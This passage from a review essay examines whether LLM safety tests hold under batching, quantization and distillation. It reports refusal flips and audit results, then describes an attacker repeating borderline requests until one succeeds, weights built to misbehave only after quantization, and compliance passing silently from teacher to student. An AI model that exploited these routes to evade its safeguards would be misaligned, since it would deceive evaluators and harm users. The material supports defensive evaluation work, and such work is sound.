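*A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) studied refusals directly in four experiments with greedy decoding. The first tested three models of 1 to 3 billion weights at batch sizes from 1 to 32. The safety prompts were harmful requests, jailbreak attempts and questions that test for social bias. Other questions, on knowledge, reasoning and truthfulness, measured capability to show whether batching affected safety more than other behaviour.

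In automated scoring, 0.51 per cent of safety labels changed with batching, compared with 0.14 per cent of capability labels. Kadadekar then had a person review 63 candidate changes, and only 17 were genuine. The other 46 were scoring errors, such as counting a reworded refusal as a change. The corrected rate was about 0.16 per cent of the full set, less than a third of the automated figure.

The second experiment covered 15 models and found no general bias against safety. Safety labels changed 0.94 times as often as capability labels. Of the safety labels that changed direction, 159 went from compliance to refusal and 81 from refusal to compliance. Safety flip rates ranged from 0 to 2.39 per cent across models. The type of safety training did not predict which models were fragile, though 15 models are too few to rule out a link. The best predictor of a model's safety flip rate was how often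 batching changed its output at all (correlation 0.91).

Kadadekar next varied which requests shared a batch of eight. This had no detectable overall effect, but the experiment could not have detected one smaller than 4.7 percentage points. Of the 31 flips, 28 were towards compliance, whereas most flips across the 15 models were away from it. So few flips are weak evidence, especially as Kadadekar could confirm that the requests had run together in only 22 per cent of cases.

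In the last experiment, Kadadekar tested the cause by rerunning 55 cases whose labels had changed in the first experiment. Each case ran on the same type of GPU, once with standard vLLM and once with its batch-invariant kernels. The standard server produced 22 label flips, all on safety prompts, and changed the wording in 25 cases. With the batch-invariant kernels, no labels or wording changed. This is strong evidence that batch-dependent arithmetic caused these flips, but it doesn't show how common they are, because Kadadekar selected cases that had flipped before.

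The 0.16 per cent figure rests on one reviewer's judgement. The 15-model experiment used an automated scorer that looked for patterns in the text, so its rates may include many errors of the same kinds that the review found in the first experiment. All the models were small or medium-sized, and Kadadekar makes no claims about very large models, servers that spread a model over many GPUs, or random sampling.

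### What a test with zero failures shows

The laboratory in the opening example sent its model 1,000 harmful requests, one at a time, and the model refused them all. If the laboratory used greedy decoding, it would learn little from repeating the test the same way, because the same kernels at the same batch size normally produce bitwise identical results. To find out whether the model would still refuse these requests when customers use it, the laboratory would have to vary the batch size, restart the server, and use the engine and default settings that customers will get.

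If 0.16 per cent of the refusals flipped in service, the laboratory should expect one or two failures in 1,000 requests, but a second test of that size under service conditions would have about a 20 per cent chance of showing none. At the same rate, a million harmful requests would produce about 1,600 failures. The true rate could be much lower if the model refuses by wide margins, or higher if the model is fragile. Blagojevich and Sunderland calculate that even zero flips in 2,400 decisions is compatible with a rate of up to 0.15 per cent.

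Recording token probabilities would make the test more informative. Fu and colleagues suggest that a single run's probabilities may be enough to estimate how much a model's answers will vary. Rounding is much less likely to change a refusal that begins with a 99 per cent token than one that begins with a 51 per cent token, though both count as one refusal in the score. This works less well for a model that reasons for thousands of tokens before it answers, since a near-tie between tokens anywhere in the reasoning could lead to a different conclusion.

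Batch-invariant kernels would stop other users' requests from affecting the model's output. If the laboratory tested and served the model with the same batch-invariant kernels, software and type of GPU, customers who sent the test requests would get the same 1,000 refusals under greedy decoding. The model could still fail on requests outside the test.

Without those kernels, an attacker can repeat a borderline request until the server's load happens to produce a response that complies. Suppose a request succeeds eight times in 1,000, as often as "New York City" appeared in the answers about Feynman. If the attempts are independent, 200 of them give about an 80 per cent chance of at least one success. Random sampling gives attackers a similar opportunity, so changing the kernels would not remove the problem for a service that uses it. In either case, a test that sends the request only once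 would usually record a refusal.

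## Do safety tests at full precision hold after quantization?

Chat models that run on phones and laptops are usually 4-bit copies of models tested at full precision, normally 16 bits per weight (Kaya, 2026, *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*). Blagojevich and Sunderland found that 4-bit quantization changed more decisions than restarting, changing the batch size or switching engines did, but none of those decisions was a refusal. A solver can work out exactly which findings still hold after quantization if the network has only a few hundred neurons, but for a language model researchers have to compare replies from the full-precision and quantized versions.

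### Small networks

Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner (2019), in *How Many Bits Does it Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?*, trained a digit classifier with 890 neurons and converted it to fixed-point versions of 6 to 10 bits. For each of 244 test images, they checked whether any slight change to the pixels could make the network answer wrongly. They used a standard verifier for the real-valued network and, for each quantized version, a solver that modelled every whole-number operation bit by bit. The real-valued network was robust to such changes on 91.4 per cent of the images.

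| Bits | Images on which the quantized network is robust | Proved robust in real numbers, but not robust when quantized | Open to attack in real numbers, but robust when quantized |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 91.4% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| 9 | 91.4% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| 8 | 88.9% | 2.9% | 0.4% |
| 7 | 86.5% | 6.6% | 1.6% |
| 6 | 69.7% | 25.0% | 3.3% |

At 6 bits, 61 of the verifier's 223 proofs did not hold for the quantized network. In at least 52 of those 61 cases, the network misclassified the unaltered image. At 9 and 10 bits, nearly all the verdicts were correct. A fifth of the attacks the verifier found did not work on the quantized network, but a different attack would have.

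Robustness across the whole set of images stays the same or falls as the number of bits drops, but results for individual images do not follow this pattern. The floating-point and 8-bit networks classify one altered image as a 0, while the 9-bit and 7-bit networks classify it as a 5. Testing at bit widths just above and below the deployed one therefore does not show how the deployed network will classify a given input.

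Some of these changes were hard to detect from ordinary accuracy. Giacobbe and colleagues also trained a network to predict students' mathematics grades, and its average error stayed between 4.2 and 4.6 points out of 100 at every precision. But the largest possible gap between the predictions for two students who differed only in gender grew from 15 points at 10 bits to 21 at 6 bits.

Adding bits can also change a network's outputs. A controller trained in 8-bit arithmetic to balance a pole kept its perfect score at 9 and 10 bits, but its outputs could differ from the 8-bit version's by about 0.1.

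The solver took a median of 18 minutes per image at 6 bits and almost nine hours at 10 bits, far too slow for a language model.

### When quality holds and refusals fall

Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, audited 51 combinations of model and number format, using six models with about 1 to 7 billion weights each. Most used GGUF, the llama.cpp engine's file format, which offers precisions from 2 to 8 bits. Another 11 used AWQ or GPTQ, two 4-bit methods that choose the rounded weights using a sample of text called calibration data.

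In nine combinations, the quality score changed by less than two points, while refusals of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 percentage points. Seven of the nine were AWQ or GPTQ copies.

| Model | Format | Change in quality score | Change in refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | AWQ | +8.3 | −61.8 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 |
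| Llama 3.2 3B | GPTQ | 0.0 | −20.9 |
| Mistral 7B | AWQ | −1.5 | −15.9 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | GGUF, 3-bit | +1.0 | −13.6 |
| Mistral 7B | GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | GGUF, 2-bit | +2.4 | −12.3 |

Kadadekar also had an AI judge label the replies. By those labels, the 4-, 5-, 6- and 8-bit GGUF formats never changed a model's refusal rate by more than 2.7 points, while GPTQ changed it by up to 51 points and AWQ by up to 57. Because the 4-bit GGUF format, Q4_K_M, changed refusal rates so little, the number of bits can't be the whole explanation. But one of the six Q4_K_M copies failed the audit's wider safety checks, so that format is not safe by default. A second AI judge agreed with the first on 90 per cent of 11,470 labels and overturned none of the nine cases, but no person checked the labels.

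The quality scores did not reflect the loss because they came from harmless tasks, such as summarising and writing code, that never call for a refusal. A model that had stopped refusing could still get full marks. Similarly, standard quantization methods minimise the difference between the original model's outputs and the quantized copy's without giving extra weight to outputs that matter for safety, as Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025) point out in *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss*. Earlier research cited by Kaya found that refusal depends mostly on the first few tokens of a reply. An error in those tokens barely changes an average over thousands of tokens.

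A developer can't correct for this by learning how quality correlates with safety. Kadadekar compared 36 pairs of quality and safety measures, and every pair correlated positively in some models and negatively in others.

Comparing the model's activations before and after quantization also failed to reveal the loss of refusals. Earlier research had found a single direction in a model's activations that largely controls whether it refuses. Kadadekar measured how closely this direction matched before and after quantization using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. The similarity stayed above 0.97 in every AWQ and GPTQ copy, including those whose refusal rates had fallen by more than 50 points.

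Cosine similarity shows only that the direction is intact, not how far a harmful request pushes the model along it or how the later layers respond. Kaya measured that distance in Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-3B and found that it did not predict behaviour well. One 4-bit copy of the Qwen model moved 0.80 units away from refusal and complied more often, but another that moved 0.61 units did not.

### Audits that found little harm

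Other studies report much smaller changes, and some report improvements. *Silent Alarm* (2026) cites work by Hong and colleagues in which moderate 4-bit quantization sometimes preserved or improved a model's trustworthiness. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto, 2026) cites a study in which moderate quantization could make models more resistant to jailbreaks, while heavier quantization made them more vulnerable. In the paper's own tests of three models with 7 to 8 billion weights, AWQ and GPTQ changed the success rate of one set of harmful English prompts by −0.7 to +2.3 points.

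*Jagged Robustness* (Agnihotri, Xu and Vath, 2026) found that quantizing Qwen3-4B could lower or raise its compliance with harmful requests, depending on the method. The model fulfilled 14.7 per cent of these requests at 16 bits, 11.0 per cent with AWQ and 19.0 per cent with a simpler 4-bit method. The simpler method also raised compliance with requests to deceive someone from 42.7 to 53.7 per cent, while scores on a multiple-choice test of truthfulness barely changed. Each test had 300 prompts, so the rise in fulfilled harmful requests is 13 replies, which makes it weaker evidence than the rise of 33 in deception.

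At the other extreme, *Q-resafe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) concluded that every method it tested made models less safe. Its most striking figure, a rise in the success rate of attacks on Llama-2-7B-Chat from 0.3 per cent to 42.4 per cent after AWQ, compares the original model under ordinary settings with the quantized model under sampling settings that make harmful answers more likely. Under the same six sampling settings, attacks on the unquantized model succeeded 18 to 30 per cent of the time, and AWQ raised the rate by 4.5 to 17.3 percentage points.

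### The method and its rounding error

A quantized copy's weights are the original weights W plus a rounding error E. Kaya tested whether refusals depend on the pattern of E or only on its size, using three chat models with 3 to 4 billion weights each.

On jailbreak prompts, Llama-3.2-3B complied 45.0 per cent of the time at full precision and 34.8 per cent at 4 bits. The 4-bit copy also refused more harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, so it had not become better at recognising harm. Qwen2.5-3B showed no clear change on the jailbreak prompts. In a separate test, Kaya supplied the first words of a compliant reply, and the 4-bit Qwen2.5-3B produced harmful content in 24.2 per cent of cases, compared with 18.0 per cent for the original. Qwen3-4B did not change significantly in either test.

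Kaya then made versions of Llama and Qwen with other errors of the same size, either by shuffling the real error among neighbouring weights or by replacing it with random noise. Compliance rose in some versions and fell in others, and the average change was close to zero. When Kaya instead scaled the real error E by a factor a, giving weights W + aE, the change in compliance grew almost in proportion to a. It appeared to reverse when a was −1, though neither model's reversal was statistically significant on its own. The direction of the change therefore came from the particular rounding error, because a general weakening of refusals under any disturbance would have shown up in the shuffled and random versions too.

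With half the real error, Llama already complied 5.8 points less often, but its average prediction of ordinary text had probably changed too little for a standard quality check to detect.

Quantization methods round the same weights differently, so they produce different errors. AWQ reproduced Qwen's shift but not Llama's, and Q4_K_M produced neither. Copies made with the same method can also behave differently. In Kadadekar's audit, Llama 3.2 3B's refusal rate fell by more than 20 points under AWQ and GPTQ. Kaya's AWQ copy of that model showed no clear change, and the GPTQ copy complied less often than the original. The two studies used different conversion software, and Kadadekar measured refusals of plain harmful requests where Kaya used jailbreaks. Either difference might explain the conflicting results, so a developer who reads that AWQ is safe or unsafe should check which copy and prompts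 were tested.

### Calibration data, size and language

Some methods also train the model on a small dataset during conversion, and the contents of that dataset can affect safety more than the rounding does. Chen and colleagues converted Llama-2-7B-Chat to 4 bits with a method called AQLM. Attacks succeeded 18.5 per cent of the time after training on ten harmless conversations and 77.4 per cent after training on ten harmful ones. At 8 bits, the rates were 17.1 and 75.3 per cent. Since 8-bit rounding is much finer but the rates were almost the same, the training probably caused most of the loss of safety.

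Quantization often reduces refusals more in small models. In Kadadekar's audit, AWQ and GPTQ lowered the refusal rate by more than 60 points for the 1-billion-weight Llama, 21 to 23 for the 3-billion one, and 12 to 16 for the 7-billion Mistral. But size alone doesn't reliably predict the loss. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, tested eight models with fewer than 2 billion weights, and the largest lost the most refusals at 4 bits. Al Hakim and colleagues report that Hong and colleagues found negligible degradation in quantized Llama 2 models with 13 billion weights. These audits offer no direct evidence about the far larger models that many companies serve.

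An English test can also understate the loss of safety. For Llama-3.1-8B under GPTQ, Al Hakim and colleagues found that the share of safe replies fell by 4.6 percentage points in English, 8.4 in Korean and 16.5 in Arabic. Only 15.2 per cent of the model's Korean replies were safe before quantization, so that share fell by more than half.

### The judge

An automatic judge makes mistakes, and quantization can change how many it makes. Suppose a model truly refuses a share π of requests, and a detector catches a share s of the refusals and correctly passes over a share c of the other replies. The measured refusal rate is

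m = sπ + (1 − c)(1 − π).

If s and c stay the same after quantization, the detector can make a real change in the refusal rate look smaller but can't create a false one. If s changes, the measured rate can change even when the true rate doesn't. Suppose the model refuses 90 per cent of requests both before and after quantization, and the detector never mistakes another reply for a refusal. If quantization alters the wording of refusals so that s drops from 0.95 to 0.90, the measured rate falls from 85.5 to 81 per cent.

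Abbas and colleagues found such detector errors. Their first detector searched the opening of each reply for phrases such as "I can't". It missed one model family's refusals because they used curly apostrophes, and it missed others that came after a long preamble. With a corrected detector, the measured refusal rate fell by 4.7 points on average at 4 bits. After two people labelled a sample of replies, the estimated rise in harmful compliance was only 2.6 points. This estimate is uncertain because the sample had 100 replies and the labellers often disagreed before settling on final labels.

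An AI judge can also underestimate a shift towards harmful content. For Qwen2.5-3B, Kaya's judge put the shift at 6.2 points, while Kaya's own labels put it at 19.4, with a wide margin of error. Many replies were cut off by the length limit just as they began to comply, and the judge tended to count these as harmless.

Safety judges are least reliable when quantization has broken the model. Quantizing Gemma-7B to 8 bits with SmoothQuant made it produce irrelevant text, which two automatic scorers recorded as a 100 per cent success rate for attacks. Al Hakim and colleagues noticed the problem and excluded the quantized model from their later comparisons. The smaller model in *Jagged Robustness*, Qwen3-1.7B, fulfilled 56.7 per cent of harmful requests at 16 bits and 77.6 per cent at 4 bits, but 42 per cent of its 4-bit replies were repetitive enough to count as incoherent. Part of that rise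 may come from rambling replies that the judge wrongly counted as helpful.

### Which decisions flip

By the margin rule, the decisions most at risk are those that the original makes narrowly. Wu, Dhiman and Koshiyama studied 16 language models in 2026, and *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) summarises their result as a straight line,

m′ ≈ c·m + b,

where m is the margin before quantization, m′ is the margin after it, and c is usually below 1. If c were 0.8 and b were −0.1, a margin of 2.00 would shrink to 1.50 and the decision would survive. A margin of 0.10 would become −0.02, and the runner-up would win.

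The shrinkage may not be universal. In another kind of model, which makes a decision in a single pass, *Sirius-Tiamat* reports that c stayed at about 1 down to 4 bits while b fell to −0.43, so margins fell by a similar amount whatever their size. The flips still clustered at small margins, as they did in *The Vulnerability Window* (2026), a study of models that score other models' answers. Across 30 combinations of model and method, at least 89 per cent of flips had an original margin less than twice the typical disturbance from quantization.

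Quantization can shrink a model's margins without changing any of its decisions. *HiFA4* (2026) compared versions of a model on questions that all of them answered correctly, and found that directly quantizing one component to 4 bits still narrowed the margins. A model quantized this way would pass the same test as the original, but a further disturbance, such as a different batch size, could change its answers more easily.

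When quantization changes a choice that the original model made by a narrow margin, the quantized model usually picks the original's second choice, which is often a mistake the original sometimes made too. In tests of AI agents that use software tools, *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (2026) found that only 0.18 per cent of failures after quantization were new. A full-precision test may therefore be a better guide to how a quantized model will fail than to how often it will fail.

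The original model's refusal rate also matters. In the tests where Kaya found a shift, the original models complied in 18 to 45 per cent of cases, so changes from compliance to refusal could offset changes from refusal to compliance. If a model refuses every test request before quantization, any change in its responses is towards compliance, so even a disturbance with no consistent direction could make it less safe.

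### Information that comes back

Unlearning is training that aims to remove particular information, such as private data, from a finished model. Wee and colleagues cite work by Zhang and colleagues (2025) in which quantized models recovered up to 83 per cent of the information that unlearning had removed.

Rounding is a likely explanation, because unlearning may change each weight only slightly. In the earlier example of 4-bit quantization, the scale was 0.15 and a weight of −0.31 became −0.30. If unlearning had first moved that weight to −0.29, it would still have become −0.30. If this happens to enough weights, the quantized copy is close to what it would have been without unlearning. A full-precision test showing that a model no longer knows something therefore needs repeating on the quantized copy.

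An attacker can also prepare weights that pass tests at full precision and misbehave once someone quantizes them.

### Repairs and what they achieve

One repair is to protect safety during the conversion itself. Wee and colleagues adjust the model before rounding so that its outputs stay close to those of the safety-trained model and away from those of the model before safety training. On a multiple-choice safety test, Llama-3.1-8B scored 62.6 per cent at full precision, 57.5 with the best standard 4-bit method and 60.1 with theirs. Converting a 7-billion-weight model took about 26 minutes, compared with 22 for the standard method. The gain depended on one setting, and was only 0.6 to 1.5 points at the other values they tried. The test also measures whether a model can recognise unsafe behaviour, not whether it refuses to take part in it.

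Chen and colleagues repair a model after quantization by training it to prefer the original model's replies to its own, changing only the weights that matter most for safety. With harmless training data, this lowered the success rate of attacks on 4-bit Llama-2-7B-Chat to 1.8 per cent, compared with 17 to 42 per cent for standard quantization methods and 0.3 per cent for the original model. The repair took 1.2 hours of GPU time. At 2 bits, attacks still succeeded 12.4 per cent of the time.

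Another approach leaves the most important weights unquantized. Al Hakim and colleagues rank weights by how much they affect safety and fairness relative to general ability, and keep the top 60 per cent at 16 bits. This gives up most of the saving, since the average is 11.2 bits per weight instead of 4. For Llama-3.1-8B, the share of safe replies in Korean was 15.2 per cent at full precision, 9.6 with ordinary AWQ and 66.1 with the top weights protected. Keeping more of the original weights should bring the copy closer to the original, so a result 51 points higher is hard to explain as preservation. Although the change looks like an improvement, results from the full-precision model would not describe this copy either. Protecting only 20 per cent of the weights, for an average of 6.4 bits per weight, still cut the success rate on one set of harmful English prompts from 9.7 per cent at full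 precision to 6.7.

Developers can also train the model in its final format. Giacobbe and colleagues trained a second digit classifier for 6-bit arithmetic, and it scored 98.47 per cent at 6 bits, compared with 98.56 per cent in floating point. Their first classifier, which had a different design and was converted after training, had dropped from 94.7 to 77.4 per cent. For language models, the training data must also cover safety. Chen and colleagues tested a method that trains at low precision on harmless conversations, and attacks on the resulting 4-bit Llama succeeded 16.9 per cent of the time.

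Kaya recommends 8 bits where memory allows, because no 8-bit copy in that study showed a significant change in refusal rate after correction for multiple tests. Individual labels still changed on 3 to 10 per cent of prompts in the test with a supplied opening, but a single changed label is weak evidence of an effect from quantization unless we know how often labels change without it. LLM.int8(), a common 8-bit method, adds its own noise. Abbas and colleagues found that rearranging a batch changed 57 to 119 per cent as many of its answers as quantization did.

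Kaya advises testing each 4-bit copy against its original on the same prompts. Labels changed on about 18 per cent of prompts for two of the three 4-bit models. At that rate, by Singh's formula, it takes about 2,800 prompts to show that a copy's refusal rate is within two percentage points of its original's.

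## Does a distilled student share its teacher's safety properties?

A quantized copy has rounded versions of the original model's weights, but a distilled student has its own weights, so there is less reason to expect findings about the student to hold for its teacher, or the reverse. People still use each as a stand-in for the other. A company may test a large model thoroughly and then serve a smaller student of it, assuming that the student is equally safe. A researcher may study a small open student to learn about a teacher that is too large to run or whose weights are private.

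### What the training objective covers

Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2026), in *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*, give the standard objective. On an input whose correct answer is y, training reduces

(1 − α) · H(y, π) + α · KL(q ‖ π),

where q and π are the teacher's and student's probabilities for each possible answer. H is large when the student gives the correct answer a low probability. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far π is from q and is zero only when they are identical. The weight α sets how much the teacher counts. Training lowers the average of this quantity over a chosen set of inputs, the transfer set.

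A low average KL is evidence about how closely the student matches the teacher on inputs like those in the set. If KL is 0.02 on some input, the two models' probabilities for any group of answers differ by at most 0.1 (by Pinsker's inequality). But the average doesn't include inputs outside the set. If the set contains only cooking questions, a student that answers them as the teacher does has the same loss whether it refuses harmful requests or complies with all of them. Adding a few harmful requests to the set may not help much. If they make up one input in 1,000, a student can get all of them wrong and still match the teacher on 99.9 per cent of the set.

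### How closely students match their teachers

Developers usually judge a student by its accuracy, which is weak evidence that it has copied anything from its teacher. Mason-Williams and colleagues cite *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton et al., 2021) for the finding that students can improve even when the teacher is an untrained, randomly initialised network.

Mason-Williams and colleagues therefore trained more than 4,000 networks and measured agreement directly. In most experiments the student had the same design and starting weights as the teacher, so a perfect copy was possible. As a control, they trained the same network on the same data without a teacher. The table shows how often each network's top answer matched the teacher's on new inputs, for one teacher per task and α = 0.9.

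| Task | Student's size | Agreement with distillation | Agreement without |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | Same | 95.8% | 95.5% |
| Small photographs | Same | 84.9% | 84.7% |
| Small photographs, teacher trained on distorted images | Same | 86.4% | 80.4% |
| Spoken commands | Same | 88.6% | 85.6% |
| Next character in Shakespeare | Same | 81.8% | 75.4% |
| Small photographs | Smaller | 50.3% | 50.2% |
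| Large photographs (ImageNet) | Smaller | 76.5% | 73.6% |
| Next character in Shakespeare | Smaller | 78.6% | 74.8% |

Networks trained separately on the same data already agree often, and distillation raised that agreement by between 0.1 and 6.4 points. The gain was smallest when the teacher fitted its training data almost perfectly, probably because such a teacher's probabilities contain little beyond the correct answers.

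Much of the added agreement was on the teacher's mistakes. For the Shakespeare network, agreement rose by up to 10 points where the teacher was wrong, but by just over 2 where it was right. Part of the difference may be that separately trained networks already agree on most of what the teacher gets right, so there was less room for agreement to rise. Even so, the student repeats more of its teacher's errors than an independent network would. These networks are tiny compared with a chat model, so the percentages don't show how closely a chat model's student would match it.

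### Refusals after distillation

In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to use distillation to make models safer. They collected replies from OpenAI's o1-mini to about 28,000 jailbreak prompts in ten languages and trained three open models on those replies. On a separate set of 3,150 prompts, o1-mini gave unsafe replies 3.1 per cent of the time. After training, Gemma-2-2B's rate rose from 5.0 to 21.6 per cent and Qwen3-8B's from 5.7 to 8.3 per cent. Llama-3-8B's rise from 12.5 to 13.9 per cent was not statistically significant. None of the students' rates moved closer to the teacher's, even though the students were trained and tested on the same kind of prompt.

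Zhang and colleagues suspect that the teacher's subtler replies make the student less safe. An AI judge classed a third of o1-mini's replies as borderline, meaning that they discussed a sensitive subject carefully instead of simply refusing. A small model may learn from such replies to discuss the subject but not to take the same care. Removing them from the training data reduced the damage to the student's safety and in some cases reversed it.

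Most transfer sets contain no harmful requests. In *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs*, Jahan and Sun (2025) trained a Llama 3 model on 25,000 harmless answers from Meditron-7B, a medical model. The student gave unsafe replies to 86 per cent of adversarial prompts, compared with 66 per cent for its teacher and 46 per cent for the Llama model before this training.

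The teacher may have little to do with such losses. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues, 2026) reports distilling three larger chat models into smaller ones using harmless instructions. For comparison, the smaller models were also trained on the same instructions without a teacher. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded, on whichever test showed the largest rise after distillation.

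| Student | Before training | Trained without a teacher | Distilled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 12.2 | 22.5 | 39.8 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 16.0 | 53.2 | 51.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 17.7 | 31.9 | 30.8 |

For Gemma and Qwen, ordinary training on harmless data weakened safety as much as distillation did. These students had already learned to refuse during their own safety training, and further training of either kind weakened that. Formatting mattered too. The runs in the table used each model's chat template, the special markers that separate the user's words from the reply. When Budathoki and colleagues distilled without the markers, Gemma's rate was 19.2 per cent and Qwen's was 17.8, close to where they started, though Llama's was still 29.8.

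Distillation does not always make a model much less safe. *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) compared six models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 with the models they were built from, and found that average accuracy at identifying risky content fell only from 76.2 to 74.0 per cent.

A teacher's safety score can also depend on software outside the model, which a student does not inherit. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the model gave unsafe replies about 10 per cent of the time with an external risk-control system and more than 20 per cent of the time without it. A company that distils the model would need to add its own risk-control system before relying on the lower figure.

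### When safety carries over

In *Can Native Safety Travel?*, Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) identify conditions under which a student does inherit safety. Most models receive safety training only after learning from general text. The teacher in this study, SafeLM-1.7B, instead learned from text in which its developers had rewritten unsafe documents as safe explanations or refusals. The student was SmolLM2-1.7B, its ordinary counterpart.

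Shang and colleagues compared two ways of distilling. In off-policy distillation, the student learns from replies written by the teacher. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the replies and the teacher supplies its probabilities for each next token. The distillation data then includes the student's own half-finished harmful replies, which the teacher might never have produced. They then trained every model further (fine-tuning) on school mathematics and measured how often harmful requests succeeded before and after.

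| Model | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| SafeLM, with standard safety training added | 0.2% | 0.8% |
| Student with standard safety training only | 2.6% | 14.2% |
| Student of an ordinary safety-trained teacher, on-policy | 1.8% | 15.8% |
| Student of SafeLM, off-policy | 0.3% | 15.5% |
| Student of SafeLM, on-policy | 0.2% | 5.2% |

The two students of SafeLM looked almost equally safe until they were trained on mathematics, after which one was three times as likely as the other to comply with harmful requests. A developer who tested them only before release would have had no warning of this difference. Customers often fine-tune open models, so a safety claim about a student may have to cover its behavior after fine-tuning.

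Even the best student was less robust than its teacher, and the gap was larger when the two came from different model families. After fine-tuning, harmful requests succeeded about 12 per cent of the time on two Llama students of SafeLM, compared with 17 to 19 per cent for the same models with standard safety training. When Shang and colleagues made a fifth or more of the later training data harmful, the SmolLM2 student was no safer than one with standard safety training, while SafeLM remained much safer than both. They had only one safety-pretrained teacher to test, so other teachers might pass on more or less.

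### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A student can also acquire a trait that its training data never mentions. Cloud and colleagues reported this in 2025 and named it subliminal learning. They told a teacher to love a particular animal, had it continue lists of numbers, and discarded any reply that contained anything other than numbers. A student trained on the remaining numbers often came to prefer the same animal.

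Their explanation depends on the teacher and student sharing a starting model, and a simplified version of the argument is short. Let both begin with weights θ, and let the teacher acquire its trait through a small change d, giving weights θ + d. On any input, their outputs then differ by about Jd, where the matrix J records how much each output responds to each weight. One small training step that reduces the squared difference moves the student's weights by ηJᵀJd, where η is the step size. The part of this movement in the direction of d is proportional to

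d · JᵀJd = |Jd|²,

which is never negative. The student therefore moves towards the teacher, or at worst sideways, even if the input is a list of numbers. If the student starts from other weights, the difference in outputs is no longer Jd and the argument fails.

A shared starting point greatly helps a student pick up its teacher's preferences, but it is not strictly necessary. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, trained many small Pythia models on number lists from teachers that preferred a particular animal, and compared them with controls whose teachers had no preference. When teacher and student were the same model, 97 per cent of students ended with a stronger preference than any control, and in those students the animal's probability rose by a median of 35 percentage points. When the two differed in both starting weights and the order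 of their training data, the figures were 19 per cent and 0.8 points. Some of the strongest transfer between different models came after training so long that it damaged the students' language.

Transfer between different models was more common when students learned from the teacher's probabilities, as many real students do. Tang and colleagues found such transfer in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, including pairs from the Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 families. In 13 of the 30 pairs, the student acquired more from the other model than from a teacher built on the student's own base model.

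Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) argues that the effect results from low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a kind of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and adds a correction to each weight matrix. The correction's rank limits how many independent directions it can use. In their experiments, transfer peaked at intermediate ranks, vanished when they trained all the weights, and mostly vanished when the system prompt (the standing instructions placed before a conversation) differed between training and testing.

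In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), Feng, Springer and colleagues repeated the comparison with the learning rate tuned separately for each rank, and the peak disappeared. Transfer was strongest at the lowest rank and fell steadily as rank increased. After training on 25,800 number lists from a cat-loving teacher, a student with a rank-1 correction named the cat as its favourite animal 87 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent for a fully trained student. Full training could also transfer the preference, but it needed far more data. Tang and colleagues also found transfer with full training, as did *Subliminal Steering* (2026), which gave the teacher a trait by directly altering the teacher's activations. Calling the effect an artifact is therefore too strong, though changing the training settings can make it appear or disappear.

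A simple test may miss the trait. Many of Feng and colleagues' student models answered "Qwen" when asked for their favourite animal in one word, but mentioned the teacher's favourite animal in replies to everyday questions.

A willingness to comply with harmful requests may pass from teacher to student in a similar way to a fondness for cats. König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, weakened two teachers' refusals by subtracting the refusal direction from their activations at several strengths. They then trained students, which started from the same models, on the teachers' replies to harmless prompts. The transfer ratio is the rise in the student's compliance divided by the rise in the teacher's, so 0 means no transfer and 1 means full transfer. The table shows how many of 100 harmful requests succeeded.

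| Strength | Llama-2 teacher | Qwen2.5 teacher | Llama-2 student | Qwen2.5 student | Llama-2 ratio | Qwen2.5 ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 6 | – | – |
| 0.10 | 14 | 23 | 1 | 12 | −0.08 | 0.32 |
| 0.15 | 45 | 59 | 5 | 25 | 0.07 | 0.35 |
| 0.20 | 94 | 83 | 25 | 41 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| 0.25 | 97 | 92 | 33 | 60 | 0.32 | 0.61 |

Qwen's students became less safe as their teacher did, while Llama's hardly changed until their teacher had almost stopped refusing. At a strength of 0.15, the Llama teacher gave 45 unsafe replies and its student gave 5, so testing only the student would not have shown how unsafe the teacher was. At 0.25, the Qwen student complied with 60 harmful requests, even though a developer inspecting its training prompts would have found nothing harmful in them.

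The ratios are rough because they rest on 100 prompts and one AI judge. Unlike the number lists, the training data was ordinary prose, so the replies may have carried visible traces of a more compliant manner. König and colleagues did not test whether disturbing the teacher in a random direction would have had a similar effect.

### What a student can leave behind

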